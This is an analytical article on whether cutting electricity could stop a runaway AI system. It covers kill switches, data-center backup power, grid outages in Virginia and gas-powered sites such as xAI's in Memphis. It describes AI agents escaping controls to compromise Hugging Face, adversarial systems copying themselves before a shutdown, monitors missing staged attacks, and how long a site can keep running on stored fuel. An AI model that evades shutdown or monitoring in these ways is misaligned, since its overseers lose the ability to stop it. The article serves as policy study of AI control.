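# Energy and power dependence as a means of controlling autonomous AI systems

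## What control through electricity means

Control through electricity is the proposal that people could stop or restrain an artificial intelligence (AI) system by cutting off its electrical power. It relies on the fact that AI systems are programs that run on computer chips, which can't compute without electricity. Supporters usually present the power cut as a last resort for when a system no longer obeys its operators' ordinary commands. Critics reply that a modern AI system has no single point where its power can be cut, and that the people able to cut its power may not know where it is running, may have no right to act, or may act too late.

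### Basic terms

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over a period of time. An electric kettle draws about 2 kilowatts, so it would use 2 kilowatt-hours if it ran for an hour. The power draw of data centers, which house thousands of computers, is usually measured in megawatts. One megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, described a site in Memphis where Elon Musk's company xAI was running 200,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. If each chip accounts for roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of its server, a site that size would draw about 300 megawatts, as much as 150,000 kettles.

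Stored energy delays the effect of a power cut. If a machine stores energy *E* and draws power *P*, it keeps running for a time *t* = *E*/*P* after the supply stops. A laptop that draws 15 watts from a 60 watt-hour battery runs for four hours. A 300-megawatt data center would need 1,200 megawatt-hours of storage to run that long, which is one reason operators rely on backup generators for outages longer than a few minutes.

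The effect of a power cut also depends on whether the electricity is being used for training or inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its numerical parameters, which takes many thousands of chips weeks or months. Developers pack these chips close together because they must constantly exchange results. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. One running copy needs far less computing power than the training did, often no more than a single server. A power cut during training halts work on the new model but does not affect finished models running elsewhere.

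Advocates of a power cut see it as a response to loss of control, a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts a stricter definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". An agent that misbehaves for an hour until an engineer stops it would not qualify. Gruetzemacher also separates adversarial cases, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it, from accidental ones, such as many AI systems interacting faster than anyone can supervise. The distinction matters for a power cut because only an adversarial system would prepare for one.

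A kill switch is any software, network or hardware mechanism for stopping a system fast in an emergency. Cutting the power is one example. An ordinary shutdown closes things in order, while a kill switch halts them at once, even if that damages the equipment. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Scientific American, September 2026), Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, who describes the factory version as one big switch that shuts off all the machines and says that for AI the switch is "more of an aspiration than a reality".

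### Dependence and control

Every computer depends on electricity, but this dependence gives someone else control only if they can find it, are able and entitled to interrupt it, and can do so in time to change what the system does. A dependence that meets these conditions is a control point. A desktop computer, a cloud service and a satellite all fail without power, but they differ greatly in how well they meet the conditions.

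A desktop computer has one power cord, and its owner can unplug it in a second. For the owner, the cord is a control point. The electricity company could also cut the computer's power, but only by cutting power to the whole house, and only if it had grounds to do so. A stranger in another city cannot use the cord. A control point is therefore always a control point for someone, and it makes little sense to ask whether a machine "has an off switch" without asking who can reach it.

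A cloud service runs on shared machines, often in several buildings. Its customers connect to a web address and usually don't know which building handles their requests. If one building fails, the provider can shift the work to another, which is part of what customers pay for. Each building depends on electricity, but someone who can cut the power to one building may not be able to stop the service. The provider is better placed to stop it because it knows where the work is running.

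Satellites are easy to find, because their orbits are public and even amateurs track them. A satellite depends on electricity as completely as a desktop computer does, but it runs on its own solar panels and batteries, so people on the ground can't cut its power. An operator can radio a shutdown command, but that is a software command and works only if the onboard computer executes it.

People can use an AI system's dependence on electricity to stop it, slow its growth, or detect it. Stopping it is the most demanding of these. To slow its growth, they can cap how many megawatts a site may draw or refuse to connect a new site. This takes legal authority but not speed, since a limit can still work when it is announced six months ahead. They can also detect a system without interrupting its power, because a site that consumes hundreds of megawatts and releases them as heat is hard to hide.

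*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists measures that serve these slower aims, including limits on the computing power used for training and computing-capacity criteria for deciding which data centers need monitoring. A site's electricity supply can serve as a crude version of both, because it limits how many chips the site can run. By the Memphis figures, a site with a 30-megawatt connection and no generation of its own cannot run more than about 20,000 chips of that kind, whatever its owner reports.

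### From Turing's remark to the 2026 debate

The mathematician Alan Turing mentioned the idea in a BBC radio talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", first broadcast on May 15, 1951. If a machine can think, he said, it might think more intelligently than we do, "and then where should we be?" (page 7 of the script, according to the Turing Archive's *Turing Quotes*). He said that even if people could keep such machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we would feel greatly humbled as a species.

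Turing grants that we could cut the power only for the sake of argument, without asking whether it would work, to reach a point about human pride. The text doesn't really support later writers who sometimes treat this as the first proposal for an AI kill switch. Oxford University Press (2018) published a reading of the line as satire on gloomy forecasts about machines, and the next sentence, in which Turing compares the danger to being superseded by the pig or the rat, does sound like a joke. But he probably intended more than mockery. He went on to say that the prospect can give us anxiety, and in another talk from about the same time he said that we should have to expect the machines to take control at some stage.

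Musk turned the passing remark into a policy proposal in April 2023, in a television interview with Tucker Carlson. According to the transcript in The Daily Wire's *Musk*, he said that really powerful AI would not run on a laptop or a phone but would need something like 100,000 powerful computers working together. Only a limited number of places could hold them, he said, and anyone could identify those places from space by their heat. He therefore suggested that it might be wise for the government to have a contingency plan for shutting off power to these sites. "You can just cut the power," he told Carlson, adding that he would cut their network connections as well.

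Carlson asked what would justify cutting the power. Musk gave the example of a system whose administrator passwords had stopped working, so that software commands could no longer slow it down, but he admitted that he had no precise answer. Five months later he raised the subject again at a closed meeting with US senators, where he spoke of data centers big enough to be seen from space (Fortune, 2023). His company later built a data center in Memphis that fits this description.

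The debate revived in the summer of 2026, after AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. American legislators responded with the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that, according to DW, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. The British government rejected a call for a kill switch. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, reported the Cabinet Office's view that the country "cannot simply turn AI off". Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) gave the usual reason, that strong AI systems run across many computers and have no single plug.

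Some of this disagreement arises because people are talking about different things. Musk's plan concerned particular sites, while the Cabinet Office's phrase referred to AI in general. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He called a global cutoff almost impossible. A person can therefore believe both that an engineer could stop a given model on a given set of servers and that no government could switch off AI.

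Other participants thought the main problems were legal rather than technical. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objected that lawmakers had left unclear who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examined the electricity supply itself and doubted that American officials could lawfully cut it fast enough.

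### Power among other kinds of kill switch

Cutting the power is one of several ways to stop an AI system. Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and three colleagues classify these methods in *AI Kill Switches*, published in November 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Their scheme starts with the intervention level, the layer of technology at which somebody steps in. Each level has an intervention owner, whoever has technical control there and can carry out a shutdown order. The owner need not be the company that developed the AI. Each level also offers a range of intervention actions, some targeted and some broad.

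At the software level, MuleSoft sells a product that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It also blocks the credentials that the agent needs for its work. At the network level, a defender can block a single internet address or sever the connections among many. Chips could also carry controls. Axios recalls a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that run only with a valid "operating license", and Nitzberg suggested to Hall a version in which every data-center chip stops unless it receives a message each minute. At the lowest level, the physical infrastructure, someone can disconnect one chip or an entire data center.

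Two differences from the levels above it explain the appeal and reputation of control through electricity. First, it does not depend on how the software behaves. A shutdown command works only while the program that receives it responds properly, and a system that had taken over its own administrator accounts might ignore the command, but no program can compute without current. Second, it needs no new invention, while licensed chips would help only if manufacturers built the mechanism into them and hardened it against tampering. In effect, electricity already works like Nitzberg's minute-by-minute message, since the machine stops when the current stops.

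Cutting power is a blunt way to control an AI system. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader interventions may cause more collateral damage, and they advise officials to look for the least disruptive mechanism that will halt the incident. Cutting off a data center interrupts service for every customer in the building. The person at the breaker may also work for a utility or a landlord and know little about what the computers inside are doing. Gruetzemacher counts power generation and distribution among five "survival dependencies" of an advanced AI system (the others are data centers, networks, robots and production), but reserves the shutdown of power infrastructure for the gravest of three classes of adversarial incident. That would mean shutting down critical infrastructure at large, a much more drastic step than disconnecting one site.

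Someone has to notice that something is wrong before using a physical switch, just as with a software switch. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring against 40 staged attacks, ten times each, and Axios reports that the monitoring missed half of them in every trial and caught only eight every time. The figures are from a report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

### The argument in six premises

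Musk's proposal and similar ones conclude that if an AI system escapes control, people can stop it by cutting its electricity. This conclusion follows if six things are true.

1. **The system needs continuous power.** Without it, the system soon stops doing whatever made it dangerous.
2. **Outsiders can interrupt every source.** That covers the grid connection and also any generator, battery or solar panel that could take over from it.
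3. **They can find the right site.** They must know which building, or which machine, is running the system at that moment.
4. **They may lawfully act, and are willing to.** Somebody with access to the switch has the authority to use it and accepts the cost of doing so.
5. **They act before the system moves.** Detection, decision and disconnection together take less time than the system needs to copy itself somewhere else.
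6. **The stop lasts.** The system does not start again when the power returns, and no dormant copy wakes up on another device.

The argument requires all six premises to hold at once. If each had a 90 percent chance of holding in some emergency, and the chances were independent, all six would hold with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. These figures are invented, and the real chances are not independent. For example, an operator who already knows the site is also more likely to act in time. A premise can also hold for one machine and fail for another.

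It makes sense to test the premises on data centers first, because the largest AI systems run there and Musk's proposal was about them. Robots and drones need a separate test because they carry their energy with them and have no fixed location.

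## What happens in a data center when the grid is cut off

Cutting a data center off from the grid usually doesn't stop its computers. A utility can open a circuit breaker and stop delivering electricity in a fraction of a second, but most operators have installed batteries and generators that take over automatically. This equipment responds the same way to a deliberate cut as to an outage caused by a storm. Whether outsiders can interrupt every source of power therefore depends on where in the supply chain they act and how long they can wait.

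### From the transmission line to the chip

Electricity reaches a large data center over high-voltage transmission lines, which often run at 230,000 volts in northern Virginia. Transformers in a substation lower the voltage. The site's main switchgear, a bank of large circuit breakers, then divides the supply among the buildings. From there the current passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which contains batteries or a flywheel, and through power distribution units that feed rows of server racks. A power supply inside each server converts the power to low-voltage direct current, and regulators next to the chip lower the voltage to about one volt.

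Backup generators usually connect at the main switchgear or just below it, upstream of the UPS. Opening a breaker above that point disconnects only the grid, but opening one below the UPS also disconnects the generators and batteries.

| Where the circuit opens | Who can open it | What loses power | What takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission line or substation | The utility, from its control room | The site's grid connection | A second line if there is one, then batteries and generators |
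| Main switchgear | The site's electrical staff | The grid supply to one or more buildings | Batteries and generators |
| UPS output | The site's electrical staff | The servers behind that UPS | A second UPS, for servers with two power cords |
| Power distribution unit | The site's electrical staff | A group of racks | The second cord, where there is one |
| Rack or server | A technician at the rack, or an administrator with remote-controlled outlets | One rack or one server | Nothing at that rack |

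The utility can open the substation breaker without the site's cooperation, but everything downstream of it belongs to the data center's owner. To shut that off, somebody has to enter the building or take over its electrical controls. In a rented building, the landlord's engineers may run the switchgear and UPS while the tenant runs the servers.

### The first minutes without the grid

When the utility opens its breaker, the capacitors in each server's power supply hold enough energy to run the server for roughly 20 milliseconds. That is about one cycle of a 60-hertz grid, which lasts 16.7 milliseconds, and the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) has to act before the energy runs out. According to Shalin Savalia, who designs data-center power systems at Amazon Web Services, in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, an electronic switch operates within a fraction of a cycle, the UPS begins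 supplying the servers from its battery, and the generators receive a start signal.

How a data center responds depends on its type of uninterruptible power supply (UPS). *Incident Review*, published in January 2025 by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, describes three designs. Central units of 2 to 5 megawatts each use a battery bank to power a whole section of a building. Rack-level units also run on batteries but supply only 3 to 4 kilowatts each. Rotary units have no large battery and instead use a spinning flywheel to keep a generator turning while a clutch connects a diesel engine. Battery units normally return to the grid by themselves once the voltage recovers, but staff typically have to switch rotary units back by hand.

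An emergency diesel generator takes about ten seconds to reach full speed. The controls then synchronize the engines and connect the servers in steps, because an engine could stall if it took on its full load at once. Within a minute or two, the generators power the site and the batteries start to recharge.

Cooling is more fragile than computing during this interval. Some operators put pumps and fans on the UPS, while others let them stop until the generators are running. Densely packed AI chips heat up quickly without coolant. Their sensors slow them down and then switch them off, so a cooling failure can stop a hall whose servers still have power.

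A grid cut can also succeed if the backup generators don't start, because the batteries then run out after several minutes and the servers stop. Operators keep spare generators and test them regularly to prevent this, so an official planning to stop an AI system could hardly rely on such a failure.

### A worked example: 100 megawatts

Consider a site that draws 100 megawatts, about a third of the estimate for Memphis, and suppose that all of it sits behind UPS batteries good for five minutes. The batteries must hold

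*E* = *P* × *t* = 100 MW × 5/60 h ≈ 8.3 MWh,

which is about as much as the batteries of 110 electric cars. With the unit sizes in NERC's review, the operator would need 20 to 50 central units, or 25,000 to 33,000 rack-level ones. There is no single battery switch to throw.

Diesel generators then supply the power. A 1,000-kilowatt generator at full load burns 71.1 gallons an hour, or 71.1 gallons per megawatt-hour, according to a consumption chart from the generator dealer Diesel Service & Supply. This is physically plausible, because diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy per liter and the generator would need to convert about 37 percent of that into electricity. At this rate, a 100-megawatt site burns 7,110 gallons an hour, or about 171,000 gallons (646,000 liters) a day.

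The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, or about 85,000 gallons here. Many operators store more. With 250,000 gallons in its tanks, the site would run for

250,000 / 7,110 ≈ 35 hours.

Once the stored fuel runs out, the data center depends on deliveries. A road tanker carries perhaps 7,500 gallons, so the site would need about 23 tankers a day, or nearly one an hour. A government that could stop the trucks would have a second, much slower way to cut the power. Fuel deliveries are easy to see and hard to replace at this scale, although an operator who expected a blockade could fill the tanks beforehand.

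The 35-hour figure also assumes that the site keeps running at full power. Anyone in control of the servers could switch most of them off to save fuel. The same tanks would last about two weeks at 10 megawatts and almost five months at 1 megawatt. One megawatt would still run more than 600 chips at the Memphis rate, which is far too few to train a leading model but plenty to run copies of a finished one. These durations are somewhat high, because large engines waste fuel at light load and much of the diesel may be in separate tanks under individual generators. Even so, waiting for the fuel to run out would work better for stopping training than for stopping inference.

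### AI training halls with less backup

Some of the largest AI data centers have much less protection. In *Infinite scale*, a November 2025 post, Scott Guthrie, who heads Microsoft's cloud business, wrote that the company chose its Atlanta site for its dependable grid supply and did without on-site generation, UPS systems and dual power cords for the graphics processors. He expected the site to be available 99.99 percent of the time, which allows for about 53 minutes of outage a year. If the utility cut power to the site, the processors would stop within milliseconds.

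This is the strongest case for the grid as a control point, and it applies to the kind of site Musk had in mind. But it is a choice about cost and building time, which a company can reverse by installing batteries. Guthrie's statement also covers only the graphics processors, so the storage and network equipment may well have ordinary backup. Other developers have instead put permanent power plants next to their data halls.

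Training can do without backup power because developers already expect it to stop often. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on up to 16,384 graphics processors, or about one every 2.8 hours. The run still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful work. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters and the other data needed to resume training. When something fails, engineers restart from the latest checkpoint.

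An abrupt power cut destroys little. If the training software saves a checkpoint every *T* hours, a cut at a random moment loses *T*/2 hours of work on average, or 30 minutes with hourly checkpoints, plus the time to restart. Some power supplies and disks will probably fail when thousands of machines come back on at once. The model remains in storage. Keeping the power off delays training at the site for as long as the cut lasts, but whoever holds the checkpoint can resume training there once power returns, or at another site that is large enough.

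### Northern Virginia, 2024 and 2026

Northern Virginia has the largest cluster of data centers in the world. Three times since 2024, data centers there drawing a total of more than a gigawatt have suddenly left the grid. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, lists events on July 10, 2024, February 17, 2025, and July 22, 2026, and puts the 2025 loss at about 1,500 megawatts. NERC published a detailed review of the 2024 event, and PJM published a timeline of the 2026 one. These unplanned events are the closest thing to a large-scale trial of what happens when data centers lose the grid.

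At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it, which is routine because many faults clear by themselves, but this one didn't. According to NERC, the attempts from both ends of the line produced six faults in 82 seconds, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds. During each fault, the local voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal, a drop too deep and too long for a server to survive on its capacitors alone.

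About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared, all of it from data centers. The data centers' own controls, not utility equipment, had moved the servers to backup power. Many of these controls counted disturbances and typically switched a site to backup after three within one minute. The site then stayed on backup until somebody switched it back by hand. About 1,260 megawatts left the grid at the third voltage drop and did not return for hours. The grid's frequency rose to 60.047 hertz because power plants were suddenly producing more than customers were using, and it took about four minutes to settle.

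The 2026 event began at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, also on a 230 kV line, this time near Ashburn. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's timeline and preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion Energy. A conductor had pulled out of its metal sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the connection overheat. The protective equipment worked properly and cleared each fault within two or three cycles.

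The line first opened at 7:56:09, and several attempts to reconnect it soon afterwards failed. Dominion recorded the first loss of demand, 2,970 megawatts, at 7:56:33. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which PJM says drove a second group of data centers off the grid. Dominion recorded this second loss, 1,099 megawatts, at 7:57:40. The pattern would fit the controls that NERC found in 2024, which count voltage disturbances, but PJM has said only that the sites' response to voltage was the likely cause.

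Savalia and Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, both put the event's size at more than 3 gigawatts. That figure dates from the first days and is too low. PJM later settled on about 3,800 megawatts. Demand across its whole system fell by 3,779 megawatts, from 99,984 to 96,205. Demand in Dominion's zone alone fell by 3,869 megawatts, more than a fifth of the zone's total. The two waves add up to slightly more than either number, perhaps because some sites had returned before others left. The recorded times don't quite match either, since PJM's demand reached its low point almost a minute before Dominion's second wave. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion that 3.8 gigawatts is the better figure.

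The frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, and PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour, much sooner than most had in 2024.

Savalia writes that inside the buildings such a transfer is "a clean success" and that the computers keep running without losing a transaction. PJM and NERC reported only on the electrical side, so the evidence for this comes largely from Savalia, an engineer who works for a major operator. But an interruption of nearly 4 gigawatts of computing would have been hard to hide, and neither body mentions one.

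These events are strong evidence that a brief loss of the grid doesn't stop a typical data center. They are weaker evidence about a long outage, because the grid was still available and nobody had to arrange more fuel. The sites were also mostly conventional, and a hall like Microsoft's in Atlanta, which has no batteries for its processors, would have been disrupted much more.

### Rules on staying connected

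Grid operators thought the data centers in the Virginia events had disconnected too easily, the opposite of what worries advocates of a kill switch. "We feel they are disconnecting too early," Emanuel Bernabeu, chair of PJM's Operating Committee, said in August. When a large block of demand disappears, frequency and voltage rise, and a large enough rise could damage equipment or trip power plants. Savalia attributes the early disconnections to data center operators, who chose sensitive settings because "a transfer to battery costs nothing and a dropped rack costs everything", and then copied the same design from one campus to the next.

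Regulators want data centers to ride through such disturbances, which means staying connected during a short dip in voltage or a small change in frequency. On July 16, 2026, six days before the largest of the Virginia events, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, issued an order titled *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026). It gave NERC until December 31 to file new standards for "computational loads", a category that includes AI data centers and cryptocurrency mines. According to the National Law Review, NERC must also require the companies behind these sites to register, and must file a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027.

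NERC (2026) put out three draft standards for comment, on studies and modeling data, operational data and communications, and the coordination of protective equipment. They set no minimum for ride-through, but PJM expects NERC to add one in 2027. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the drafts had passed their final ballot by mid-October. The drafts covered sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kV or above. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November.

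PJM filed its own ride-through requirements on November 16, before the later NERC rules. The filing, summarized in PJM (2026), would apply to computing sites of 50 megawatts or more from January 16, 2027. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would get a year. Under a September draft, *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026), a site could reduce its consumption during a voltage dip but would have to return to more than 90 percent of its earlier level within two seconds of the voltage's recovery. It would also have to keep drawing its normal power while the frequency stayed between 58.8 and 61.2 hertz. The frequency in July 2026 stayed well within those limits.

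The same draft compares other regions' rules. Texas also allows two seconds for recovery, but it exempts many sites that were operating or had signed connection agreements by November 14, 2025. MISO, which operates the grid in much of the Midwest, has drafted a limit of one second. Dominion requires data centers to withstand at least six reconnection attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, almost exactly the sequence that drove 1,500 megawatts off its system in 2024.

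Ride-through rules would not make a data center easier to switch off, because they govern disturbances that last seconds, and a site can still start its generators if power does not return. Registration might help more, because it would at least give the authorities a list of whom to contact. NERC's draft defines an owner and an operator for each large computing site and mentions AI training by name.

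### Emergency power-off

An emergency power-off (EPO) system cuts the electricity to the computers themselves, so it shuts them down where a grid cut would not. It is usually a large red button near the exit of a computer room. Pressing it trips the breakers that feed the servers, including those on the output of the UPS, and normally stops the room's cooling as well. The generators may keep running, but their current no longer reaches the servers. The breakers stay open until somebody resets them.

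These buttons exist for fire safety. Water on live electrical equipment endangers firefighters, current can keep feeding a fire, and fans spread the smoke. In the United States, Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, a model code that most states have adopted, calls for a way to disconnect both the electronic equipment and the dedicated cooling in a computer room. It also requires that UPS batteries be disconnected from the equipment they supply. Article 645 is optional, though, and designers can leave the button out if they follow the code's ordinary wiring rules instead. Since 2011 the code has also exempted some critical facilities that have trained staff on duty at all times and an approved shutdown procedure.

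Many operators welcome the exemptions, because a single button by the door can cut the power despite the two utility feeds, duplicate batteries and spare generators they have paid for. A visitor might mistake it for the door release, or a contractor might lean a ladder on it. Operators who must have a button often put it under a hinged cover or require two separate actions to trigger it.

On March 10, 2021, fire destroyed a data center in Strasbourg belonging to the French cloud company OVHcloud. The local fire service reported that the site had no general cutoff and that cutting the electricity took about three hours. Cutting power to a large site can therefore be slow even when the people at the scene have every reason to act and nobody is trying to stop them.

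At 3:19 p.m. on October 15, 2022, a fire broke out in a battery room at an SK C&C data center in Pangyo, South Korea. At 4:52 p.m., power to the entire building was cut so that firefighters could use water safely. This took down the servers of Kakao, which runs the country's dominant messaging app. The fire was out before midnight, but Kakao's disruption lasted 127 hours and 30 minutes, according to South Korea's science ministry. Kakao spent much of that time restoring tens of thousands of servers and the services on them, so an abrupt power cut can keep a system down for much longer than the power is off.

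An EPO button is useful for stopping an AI system because no program on the servers can override it, provided the circuit is hardwired and doesn't run through the building's management software. But one button normally covers only one room, and a 100-megawatt site has many rooms. If the batteries are inside the racks, a button that trips only the upstream breakers would leave the servers running for a few more minutes. Whoever wants to use the button also has to be in the building or be able to give orders to someone who is.

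## Data centers that generate their own electricity

Some AI developers now build power plants next to their data centers and use them, rather than the grid, as their main source of power. These plants usually burn natural gas from a pipeline and run around the clock. The industry calls this behind-the-meter generation, because the electricity reaches the servers without passing through the utility's meter. Some of these sites also keep a grid connection. Others run as islands, entirely on their own power, so a utility could not shut them down by cutting off grid electricity.

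### Why developers build power plants

Data centers generate their own electricity mainly because connecting to the grid can take years. In northern Virginia, a new data center can wait as long as seven years for a connection, according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a 2026 analysis by the energy-data company Cleanview. In Texas, large customers waiting for a connection had requested about 226 gigawatts by November 2025, up from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024.

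Thomas estimates that an AI data center brings in $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt, so a 100-megawatt site that opens three years early earns an extra $3 billion or more. On-site power usually costs more than grid power, since the small turbines and engines that developers can get quickly waste more fuel than a large plant, but the difference is small compared with this revenue. One megawatt running all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours. If on-site power cost $50 more per megawatt-hour, a steep premium chosen for illustration, the developer would pay an extra $438,000 a year, or about 4 percent of what that megawatt earns.

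Government policy has also encouraged data centers to generate their own power. In March 2026 the White House asked AI companies to pledge to "build, bring, or buy" their own power, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. Thomas suggests that a 2025 Texas law, which lets the grid operator disconnect very large customers when the grid is under stress, may have encouraged developers there to generate their own. If he is right, the threat of disconnection has led some data centers to use power that the grid operator can't cut off.

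Thomas counted 59 American sites with plans to generate about 90 gigawatts of their own power, more than a quarter of the country's planned data center capacity. Other counts are higher. BloombergNEF found 114 gigawatts of on-site gas power planned worldwide, with almost 90 percent of the projects in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks power projects, put the American total alone at 189 gigawatts by the middle of 2026, about double its figure six months earlier, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026). Plans are growing so fast that the different dates of the counts could explain some of the gap, but the researchers are clearly also counting different projects.

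Thomas and BloombergNEF both found only about 2 gigawatts of on-site generating capacity in operation, and 60 percent of the capacity on Thomas's list has only been announced or is in early planning. He expected around 3 gigawatts to be operating by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 a year later. About two-thirds of the giant data centers proposed in 2025 would rely on the grid alone, according to the Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026).

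### Who holds the switch

| Arrangement | What someone must interrupt | Who controls it | How long the site runs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid supply with backup generators | The substation breaker, then diesel deliveries | The utility; fuel suppliers | Often a day or more at full power |
| On-site gas plant with a grid connection | The breaker and the gas supply | The utility; the pipeline company; the plant's operator | Indefinitely, if the plant can carry the load and only the grid fails |
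| Islanded gas plant | The gas supply or the generators | The pipeline company; the plant's operator | Up to an hour or so on gas left in the pipe, then perhaps two hours on batteries |
| Dedicated nuclear reactor | The reactor, and any grid connection | The reactor's operators; the utility | Only as long as its batteries and backup generators last |
| Solar panels with batteries | The site's own breakers | The site's owner | Indefinitely, since nothing arrives from outside |

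A data center with its own power plant can still lose power when its grid connection opens. Supply and demand have to match within seconds, or protective equipment shuts the generators down. Suppose a site uses 500 megawatts and gets 300 of them from the grid. When the utility opens its breaker, the site has to switch off 300 megawatts of servers almost at once or cover the gap from batteries. Otherwise its own generators shut down too, and the whole site loses power.

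A site that can generate its full load avoids this problem. Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus built for OpenAI, is getting closer to this. Thomas reports that its developer, Crusoe, is adding about 1 gigawatt of gas turbines so that training can start before the full grid connection is ready, after which the turbines can serve as backup. Once the site has both sources, it will be harder to cut off than one that depends only on the grid or only on gas. A pipeline will supply its backup turbines, whereas the backup generators at an ordinary data center draw on a tank that can run out.

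An islanded gas site runs for a while after somebody closes a valve, because the gas already in the pipe keeps flowing. Take a 100-megawatt plant that turns 35 percent of its fuel into electricity. It burns 100/0.35 ≈ 286 megawatts' worth of gas, or about 27,800 cubic meters an hour at normal atmospheric pressure. S&P Global reported plans for an 11-kilometer branch line to a data center's power plant in Pennsylvania. If such a line were 40 centimeters wide, its volume would be about 1,400 cubic meters. If the turbines could run until the pressure fell from 50 to 30 times atmospheric, the pipe would supply

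1,400 m³ × (50 − 30) = 28,000 m³,

which is enough for an hour. A valve at the plant's own fence would stop the turbines much sooner.

Batteries add more time. Meta's planned site in Bowling Green, Ohio, includes a 350-megawatt gas plant and batteries that hold 678 megawatt-hours, according to Thomas. Fully charged, the batteries hold enough energy to match the plant's full output for about 1.9 hours (678/350). They would often hold less, because they are normally used to smooth out the sudden swings in power that AI training causes. As with diesel, anyone in control of the servers could make the energy last longer by switching most of the servers off.

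A reporter who toured the Three Mile Island nuclear plant for The Atlantic's *Inside the Dirty, Dystopian World of AI Data Centers* (2026) found a red button that shuts down the reactor, with an identical spare above it. Microsoft has agreed to buy most of the reactor's output once it restarts, but the electricity will go into the grid. If an operator shut down the reactor, Microsoft's data centers would keep running on power from other plants.

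If a reactor fed only a data center, its operators could cut off that power by stopping the chain reaction, which takes seconds. Withholding fuel would be too slow in an emergency, because large reactors usually run for 18 to 24 months between refuelings. But reactors also need outside power for their safety systems, so even a dedicated one would probably keep a grid connection that the data center could use. Fermi America, a Texas developer, plans four large reactors for its campus, but according to Thomas they are years away from a permit.

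A data center running on its own solar panels and batteries would need no fuel or grid power that outsiders could cut off. To supply 100 megawatts day and night, a sunny site would need at least 400 megawatts of panels, covering perhaps 10 square kilometers, and 1,400 megawatt-hours of batteries to get through a 14-hour night. Nobody could hide a site that large, but shutting off its power would require someone to go in and open the breakers. A week of cloud would cut the output sharply, which is one reason developers who promise renewable power tend to build gas plants first.

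### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

Most of the self-generated power in operation belongs to Musk's xAI, which SpaceX acquired in 2026 and renamed SpaceXAI. Thomas attributes 1,498 of the roughly 2,000 operating megawatts to the company's two large data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. A utility has very different powers over each data center, even though the two look like one complex.

Colossus 1 opened in 2024 in a former appliance factory. The grid couldn't supply it in time, so xAI brought in mobile gas turbines. By May 2025 the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), was delivering 142 megawatts through a new substation. It expected to reach 300 megawatts by the end of that year if the regional supplier, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), agreed. Both figures come from MLGW's *xAI Update* (2025). The 300 megawatts would cover the whole draw estimated earlier for 200,000 chips.

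xAI also signed an agreement to use less grid power when demand is high. TVA's chief executive at the time, Jeff Lyash, told reporters that the company had committed to install batteries and to show that it could respond within 30 minutes of a request, as the public broadcaster LPM (2024) reported. But an agreement of this kind limits what the site takes from the grid. xAI can comply by running on batteries or turbines, without switching off a single chip.

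The same utility, MLGW, also sells gas and water to Colossus 1. According to MLGW's *xAI FAQ*, its agreements with xAI include guaranteed use of its gas pipeline. Unlike at most self-powered sites, one organization could therefore physically open the substation breakers and close the gas valve, leaving the site with only its batteries and any stored fuel.

Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, just north of the state line, but its power plant is on Stanton Road in Southaven, Mississippi. According to *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, in the newsletter Measured AI, only one of xAI's three data centers drew firm power from the grid, and the other two ran entirely on the Southaven plant. If so, the Memphis utility could disconnect Colossus 1, but Colossus 2 would keep running.

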